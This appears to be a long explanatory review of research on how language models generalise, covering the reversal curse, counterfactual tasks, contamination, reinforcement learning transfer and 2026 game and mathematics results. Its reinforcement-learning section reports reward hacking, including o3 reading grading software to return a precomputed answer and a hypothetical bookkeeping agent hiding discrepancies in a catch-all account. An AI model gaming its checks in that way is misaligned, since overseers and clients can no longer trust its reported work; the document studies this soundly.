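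Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities on a list, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

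The training objective explains much of this. A sentence that ends with the composer's name trains the network to predict the composer from the work, but not the work from the composer. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model called GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% right on one of the reversal tests, while Llama, which predicts the next token, got none right. More text doesn't solve the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the problem persisted after trillions of tokens of training, and that also training on reversed text largely overcame it.

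Studies from 2026 suggest that the effect persists whenever a model learns facts in only one order by predicting the next token. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the models understood inverse relations, and that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined networks that could answer in both directions and found signs that they stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries rather than as a single, general fact.

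This matters less for an agent that works from documents. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so a bookkeeping agent with the supplier list open can look up a firm by name or by account number. The agent should not reverse every statement, however. If every invoice from one supplier is for paper, it doesn't follow that every invoice for paper comes from that supplier. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise notes that tests of reversal are fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original.

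### Unfamiliar rules and unlikely answers

Base-9 addition was one of 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. GPT-4 did worse under nearly every changed rule, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Change to the rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Writing short programs | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
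| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

The chess result is hardly better than guessing, which would get half the answers right. But GPT-4's base 9 score rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. It improved without retraining, so it already had most of the ability it needed but didn't use it reliably. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale, and think that people may also need extra time under unfamiliar rules.

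GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models showed a comparable gap in the 2026 Brainfuck experiment, where they did far worse when they couldn't use Python to generate the code. Using Python would also make base-9 arithmetic trivial for any agent that can run code. Models still have this weakness when they work without tools, but it now affects fewer of their final answers.

A language model can also apply a familiar rule less accurately when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. How common the shift was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift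 of 13 places, which is common on the internet. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is rare, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Suppose the model decodes the letters imperfectly, and the evidence from them favours the correct message over a more familiar sentence by 10 to 1. If the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in the training text, the combined odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. A system that applied the cipher exactly would give the familiar sentence zero probability, however common it was.

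Reasoning models are much less sensitive to frequency, but they still show the effect, sometimes by using more tokens instead of giving wrong answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 got 92% of the most likely cipher messages right and 47% of the least likely. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word as accurately as from the first, but used far more tokens. The 2026 comparison of Python with OCaml showed much the same pattern.

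### School arithmetic with irrelevant details

GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with more steps, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem with such a clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

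| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models' scores. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues argued that even the changes in the weaker models' scores could be due to chance, because the original test had only 100 questions. A model that is right 93% of the time will often score between 88% and 98% on a test that short. Mirzadeh and colleagues prefer a different statistical test, but accept that the differences aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

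The results with irrelevant clauses are harder to dismiss, though some of the clauses are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left the donated items out of the calculation. Many people might do the same. Testing schoolchildren on the same problems would show how much of the drop in the models' scores comes from the wording.

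The effect was still present in September 2026. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test with new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.7 and added plainly irrelevant filler as a control. Misleading clauses lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Filler that contained a number lowered it by five to seven, and filler without digits made no detectable difference. So the extra length doesn't cause the errors, but a stray number causes some of them, even in a sentence that has nothing to do with the question. The ten-point drop is smaller than those of 2024, but the clauses are different, so it is only weak evidence of a trend.

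### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles and varied only the size of each. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, but $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models began to use fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

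Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few larger versions of the river puzzle in training because they are scarce on the web, which would make this another frequency effect.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake. The models got zero for failing to solve river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In a replication, one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen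 ran only a few trials.

Lawsen's two points about length are inconclusive. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, far below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen concedes that models stop well before they have to. The program that solves the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can produce it from memory. Although producing it is good evidence that a model can solve the puzzle, it is weak evidence that the model worked out the rule.

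Later work partly supported each side. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. When tested only on solvable versions of the river puzzle, models handled more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk version, which takes over a million moves, without error. They told the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and had several runs vote on each move. The failure on long puzzles therefore depended heavily on the setup around the model. Most office procedures require carrying out known steps reliably, which is a different skill from discovering them.

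### Shortcuts and partial rules

Several of these errors look like shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't the reason for it. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so recognizing the hospital helped in training, but the network usually did worse on images from other hospitals. The kiwi mistake may have a similar cause. In most school problems, every number belongs in the calculation, so a model that uses them all will usually be right.

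Another possible explanation is that the network memorises its examples, which isn't always a fault, because some rare cases can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A third is that it has learned a rule that works only near its training examples. On the longer SCAN commands, the network did fairly well with sequences just beyond the training limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 word problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra clauses.

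Networks can also learn general procedures, and researchers have identified some of them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer they had trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised its examples, then developed a method based on sines and cosines that also gave the right answers for sums it had never seen. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate answer while another computed its last digit, 5. The network used the same last-digit component in very different texts, for example when predicting the year of a journal volume.

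Claude's method shows why "rules or surface patterns" is partly a false choice. A component that links the final digits 7 and 5 to the ending 2 works for every such sum in base 10, including sums nobody has ever written down, and fails in base 9, so it is a rule that holds over a limited range. Bouchard is right that such ranges exist and can end abruptly. But the experiments give little support to the view that they always extend "just barely" beyond the training data, and changes to network design, training objective and prompt have all moved the boundary.

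### Test questions in the training data

Contamination makes a model's range look wider than it is. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new problems and has memorised the answers to 40% of a published test. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 70% of the others, so its score is

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.82 .$$

A new test of the same difficulty would show the 12-point difference. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned new problems that matched GSM8K and kept them private. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions.

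The two tests have to be equally difficult, and human scores are the best way to check. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. People did better in 2025, so the newer questions were probably not harder. A plausible explanation is that the models' training data contained the 2024 questions, though different topics might also suit people and models differently.

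Altered tests can become contaminated too. Once a benchmark with irrelevant details about kiwis is public, a developer can train models on thousands of similar problems, and a higher score then shows only that the models have learned to ignore that kind of detail. Rebuilding the clauses, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* did, partly solves this. Private tests work better, provided the questions don't leak through the companies whose models are tested.

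### Changing the facts of a case

Professionals often have to work out what would have happened if one fact had been different. Suppose a customer paid £120 for goods priced at £100 plus delivery. What would the bill have been if the goods had cost £80? Answering means inferring from the actual bill that delivery cost £20, then keeping that charge fixed and changing only the price of the goods, which gives a bill of £100. The question is easier if it states the delivery charge, because the first step is no longer needed.

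*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used short programs to test models on two kinds of question. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when they had all the values, but got less than half right when they first had to infer a hidden one. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests this is because training data records what happened and almost never what would have happened otherwise. However, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) found in *Counterfactual reasoning* that transformers can make this kind of inference in a simple numerical setting, and that more varied training data helps.

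In criminal law, changing one fact can change the verdict. A man who takes a bicycle from outside a shop is guilty of theft if he meant to steal it, but not if he honestly mistook it for his own, even though the other facts are the same. *PROSE* (2026) uses pairs of cases like these to study "guilty bias" in systems that predict judgments. A language model rewrites a real case so that exactly one element of the offence is missing. The model may not add people or events, or bring in self-defence, mental disorder or the defendant's age. If the defendant committed several acts that would each be enough for a conviction, the change must apply to all of them.

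These strict rules matter because ordinary tests can hide the bias. Suppose 99% of recorded cases end in conviction. A system that always convicts would score 99% on a random sample, but 50% on the pairs, and zero if it had to get both verdicts in a pair right. In 2024, Kepu Zhang and colleagues found a weakness of this kind when they added innocent versions to three collections of criminal cases. Even the best model had an F1 score below 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and mistaken verdicts lower the score. Some of the models specialised in law, and training on ordinary court records may well have taught them to look for the right charge without checking whether any applied.

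Those models are two years old, and their score is weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. More recent systems also divide the work among several agents. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which language models working alone didn't reliably grasp the elements of an offence or apply them to the facts. Performance improved when separate agents extracted the legal rule, analysed the facts and combined the results. A law firm could check whether such a system uses the facts by taking fifty closed files, having a lawyer change one decisive fact in each, and counting how often the system's advice changes accordingly.

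## What reinforcement learning transfers to new tasks

Developers now use reinforcement learning to give models much of their practice at realistic work. Bouchard doubts that practice on some tasks improves performance on very different ones. If it did, nobody would need to build practice ledgers for every kind of firm. Researchers first studied such transfer in games, using networks that started from random weights, with no training on text.

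### Agents that start from nothing

Irpan (2018), who worked in the field, bluntly criticized its early results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, needed about 83 hours of play to reach the human level on the median of 57 Atari games, most of which people pick up within minutes. Designing the reward was also difficult. In one experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the robot learned to tip the block over. Salesforce had similar trouble when it trained a model to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The scores rose, but the summaries contained fragments such as "Button has out-qualified."

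Learning from scratch still takes an enormous amount of experience. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that needed 20 billion steps to earn 71% of the maximum reward in Craftax, a game of crafting and fighting.

Many early studies tested agents on the same game levels they had trained on, so their scores were little evidence of generalisation. In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels and the agent has to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Procgen, their follow-up, extended the test to 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones, though larger networks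 generalised better.

The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so this gap was $R_P - \hat{R}$ in the notation used earlier, and more variety in training closed it. Variety doesn't help if every training level shares the same misleading feature. In CoinRun, the coin always sits at the far end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had learned the wrong rule. More levels of the same kind would not have corrected this, but putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

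Go programs have gaps of a different kind. KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against that copy, although it otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo reacts too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

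KataGo's developers added positions like these to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. Newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against that defence, 81% against a version trained in repeated rounds against new attackers, and 78% against one with a different network design, mostly with new versions of the same ring. The rules of Go hardly ever change, so distribution shift over time can't explain these losses. They are good evidence that deep reinforcement learning can leave large gaps in a superhuman skill. But finding the gap took a determined search, and ordinary opponents hardly ever exploit it. For an employer, gaps like this matter most where somebody gains by finding them, such as a fraudster who sends false invoices.

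### Rewarding answers that pass a check

A language model starts reinforcement learning with everything it learned in pretraining. With verifiable rewards, the procedure is simple:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. The model writes several answers, often eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
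4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better answers likelier and those of the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one update.

In a common version called GRPO, the size of each push depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight pass, each of them gets $+1.73$ and each of the other six gets $-0.58$. The model never sees a worked solution. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, it learns to reproduce worked solutions one token at a time.

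If all eight answers fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes finds a correct answer by itself, so the training may only be able to strengthen abilities the model already has.

### Whether practice creates new ability

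Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. They score 5% and 50% with a single attempt per problem, and 99.9% and 50% with 128 attempts. The second model is much more useful, but the first can occasionally solve problems that the second can't.

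In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, reported a similar crossing in real models. On a set of programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt from 23.8% to 28.1%, but with 128 attempts, the original model solved about 50% of the problems and the trained one only 42.8%. They also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The original model solved every problem the trained model did, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

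Lucky guesses make this result harder to interpret. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess evenly, however. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning, the trained model scored higher at every $k$ on AIME.

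Other researchers replied with longer or more controlled training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, code, science and logic. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had done worst. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then chain more than two, which supervised training on the same pairs didn't achieve.

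These results suggest that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer training can combine them into new ones. The difference may not matter much to an employer, who needs the first answer to be right and has no program to pick the correct one out of 128. It matters more for Bouchard's claim, because if reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities gained in pretraining, how far it transfers to new tasks depends on how well pretraining generalises.

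### Reinforcement learning against imitation

In 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. What the model learned through reinforcement learning therefore transferred to the new rule, though it still failed about 85% of the time.

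In the April 2026 study *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on mathematics, giving one copy of each supervised fine-tuning and another reinforcement learning on the same data. They then tested all of them on mathematics and general questions. The last row averages five tests of science and everyday knowledge, including the two above it.

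| Test | Qwen3-4B, original | imitation | RL | Qwen2.5-7B, original | imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| School science (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Average of five general tests | 38.0% | 32.6% | 47.8% | 53.7% | 40.8% | 55.6% |

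The averages make reinforcement learning look better at transfer than it was. The larger model scored 14.8 points higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but only 1.9 of those points were a gain over the original model. The other 12.9 were points that the copy trained by imitation had lost. The smaller model gained 9.8 points from reinforcement learning, mostly on the common-sense test, where the original had scored no better than guessing among five options. Mathematics practice may simply have taught it to answer in the required form. Still, keeping existing skills is valuable if a company wants to train one model for many jobs.

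Shi and colleagues also looked inside the networks for features, which are recurring patterns of activity. They selected questions that the original model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, and found a small set of features that were more active in the trained model across all five general tests. Switching these features off made the trained model miss 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the original model made it answer 13% to 56% correctly. They infer that the original model had the knowledge but didn't use it. Part of this effect would appear by chance, because a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to one of the three others will be right a third of the time. But changing these features also affected results on two tests that were not used to select them, so chance is less likely to explain the whole result.

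*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, May 2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts, using four benchmarks, including SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice". Fu and Liu fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on worked examples, then gave them reinforcement learning, which helped both models on all four benchmarks. The improvement was clearest on SCAN commands longer than any in training, where Llama's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5% with a pass-or-fail reward, and to 23.4% with partial credit for naming the right actions and arranging them in the right pattern.

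Fu and Liu then measured pass@k in separate runs. On a single attempt, the supervised model got 11.0% of the long commands right and the RL-trained model with partial credit got 23.9%. With ten attempts, the scores were 23.8% and 24.4%. The supervised model could already produce nearly as many correct answers, but it ranked them below sequences made of fragments common in training. This closely fits Yue and colleagues' interpretation. Most of the gain came on commands only slightly longer than the practised ones. The RL-trained model still got more than three-quarters of the long commands wrong on a single attempt, so practice on short commands seems to have helped far less than the 2022 prompt that split each command into parts.

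### High scores in training and none elsewhere

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at cases it didn't practise. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer school science questions as one of two characters. One character answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time and got 40% right under either label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose to 63%, close to the 65% Gemma had scored before the fine-tuning, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell to zero.

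A simple model of the training explains the fall. Treat the network as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, where behaviour $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns average reward $r_i$ on the training tasks. Each weight depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and training changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mixture's average reward. Behaviours that earn more than average grow and the others shrink. What a behaviour does outside the training tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so a bad habit there can grow along with a good one in training.

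The formula also helps explain the CoinRun agents. If two behaviours earn the same above-average reward, the one with the larger initial weight grows faster. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward in training, so the agent's starting tendencies determine which one it learns. A language model's starting tendencies come from human text, which is probably one reason it learns sensible rules from rewards more often than a network that starts from nothing.

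In another version of the experiment, meant to resemble a firm retraining its agent every year, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and trained a model to refuse any after a cutoff. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 and then for 2026 moved the cutoff forward each time, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027. The researchers planted these behaviours themselves and warn that natural failures may look quite different. Their experiments show that success in training doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, even when the underlying task is the same, but they don't measure how often ordinary training fails this way.

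### Practice at the edge of ability

Because groups of answers that all pass or all fail teach nothing, a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, a September study, replaced it with programs that generate new problems during training. Each generator has adjustable settings. For a probability task, they are the number of dice and the number of faces. If a model solves $s$ of $n$ attempts at a problem, the method values the problem at

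$$\rho = 1 - \frac{s}{n} \quad\text{if } s \ge 1, \qquad \rho = 0 \quad\text{if } s = 0 .$$

A setting with one success in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one with eight successes scores 0. The program focuses on high-scoring settings and repeatedly makes small changes to them, some of which produce slightly harder problems.

After 500 training steps, the model solved 71.8% of the dice problems in the test, compared with 33.3% for the best standard method with the original settings. On the hard problems it solved 72.6%, while the standard methods stayed below 5.5%. The small changes mattered most, since the score was only 33.5% without them. On three other tasks, after 200 training steps, the model beat the best alternative by about 4 to 6 points.

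The test used settings that the program had excluded from training, so the model generalised to new sizes of problem. But each model was trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle, so the results are little evidence of whether a model that is good at dice would be any better at invoices. Faro and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a generator with adjustable settings. Somebody could write one for duplicate invoices or late payments, but could hardly write one for a supplier dispute that depends on what two people said on the telephone.

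### From mathematics and code to the office

Some office work can be checked as clearly as mathematics. A program can confirm that an agent updated the right customer record and sent one notice to the right team. Other work is assessed late or depends on someone's judgement. A patent examiner may take months to answer a letter, and a tax office may question a deduction years after it is claimed.

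The evidence is mixed on whether training on tasks with checkable answers helps with other tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most had improved in mathematics but not much in other fields, although models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried the leading models on its own work, they did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on designing experiments. Poor transfer from checkable tasks would explain this result, but designing experiments may also just be harder.

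Companies can extend the rewards by having another model grade work against a list of criteria. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used this method to improve a model's medical answers by up to 28% relative to training with a single overall grade. However, the grader's mistakes carry over into the training. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that as they trained a model harder to score well with an imperfect automatic judge, the judge's score kept rising, while the quality it was supposed to measure rose at first and then fell.

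A company might reward a bookkeeping agent whenever the accounts balance. The agent could learn to trace each discrepancy, or it could learn to post every unexplained difference to an account called "Sundry 2", which earns the same full reward for less work. After deployment, the client finds £4,000 that nobody can explain. The check in training ignored a mistake that the client cares about, so the loss $L$ differs between training and use even if the cases don't. The agent would have done the same thing on its practice ledgers, so the problem isn't poor generalisation, though it looks like that from outside.

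Real models do find such tricks. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, had searched the grading software for the answer that software had already calculated, and returned it. Some tricks are less obvious. In March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 had built rough text versions of two video games, a METR evaluator wrote that models' work, unlike people's work, often looks good initially but "worse and worse upon deeper examination". Training with hurried graders could produce that pattern, but so could a lack of skill. A company could find out which by having experts spend an hour on a random sample of the outputs that its automatic grader had passed, and checking whether their scores fall as the grader's rise.

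### Slay the Spire

One of the games Opus 4.6 copied was Slay the Spire, in which the player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. An early mistake can ruin a run hours later. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which models play the game by clicking on the screen. According to *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026), models that could barely beat the game a few months earlier now won more than 90% of their runs at the easiest setting, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

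The game is nearly ten years old, so models may know its strategy from the web. Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At its hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of its runs, while top players win about 95%. Mantell and Stewart take this as a sign that the scores don't come solely from prior knowledge. That seems right, although advice about the first game probably helps with the second.

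It is unclear what OpenAI trained Astra on. Astra may have practised on this game, on other card games, or only on using a computer and planning ahead. The training of *Amber Eye*, a program by the hobbyist 8e9f, is public. Its network began with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and played 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters. Amber Eye plays far better than Astra but can do nothing else. If OpenAI had trained Astra on the game nearly as intensively, one would expect it to win more than 17% of its hardest runs, so broader skills probably account for a good part of the gain.

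Results in other games support the same conclusion. In September 2026, Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. According to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026), Astra wrote its own harness and could consult the game's source code. Epoch AI tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based adventure game, because it is so obscure that models are unlikely to know it from training. In early trials, models scored well below an expert and didn't improve with repeated play. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average in Epoch AI's tests.

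OpenAI may have trained its models on games in general, so these gains could still be transfer between similar tasks. A program can also score all three games, much as it can check mathematics and code, so success at the games is weak evidence about office work that a program can't check.

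## What AI proofs of 2026 show about generalisation

A model that wins a game like NetHack hasn't discovered anything, because people already play such games well. Bouchard argued that language models generalise weakly, largely on the premise that none had yet produced a correct and new idea in any field, despite having learned from nearly everything written down and answering billions of prompts a day.

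By November 2025, there were few examples of AI producing new mathematics. In October, OpenAI's Kevin Weil had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in print. Other results were new. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch had paired a language model with an automatic scorer and found better solutions than any previously known to a problem about arranging points. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof about quantum computing. Taken literally, the premise was already false. Bouchard could have replied that these ideas were small, or that the scorer and the expert deserved much of the credit, but the results of 2026 were far bigger.

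### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$ pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points. Shrinking the grid gives more. Since $65 = 5\times13 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, each grid point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, so a grid shrunk by that factor has about $8n$ unit pairs. Using $1{,}105 = 5\times13\times17$ instead gives about $16n$. Each extra suitable prime needs a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

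In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. It showed that for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, one can place $n$ points so that at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs are one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. He stayed within this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead fixed the primes, moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, and projected the resulting points onto the plane.

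*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the main ingredients of the disproof to published number theory. Others had already used such sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, explains that people missed the idea here because the main estimate within any single number system is the same as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered letting the systems grow, but found the prospect "very scary".

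Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t ,$$

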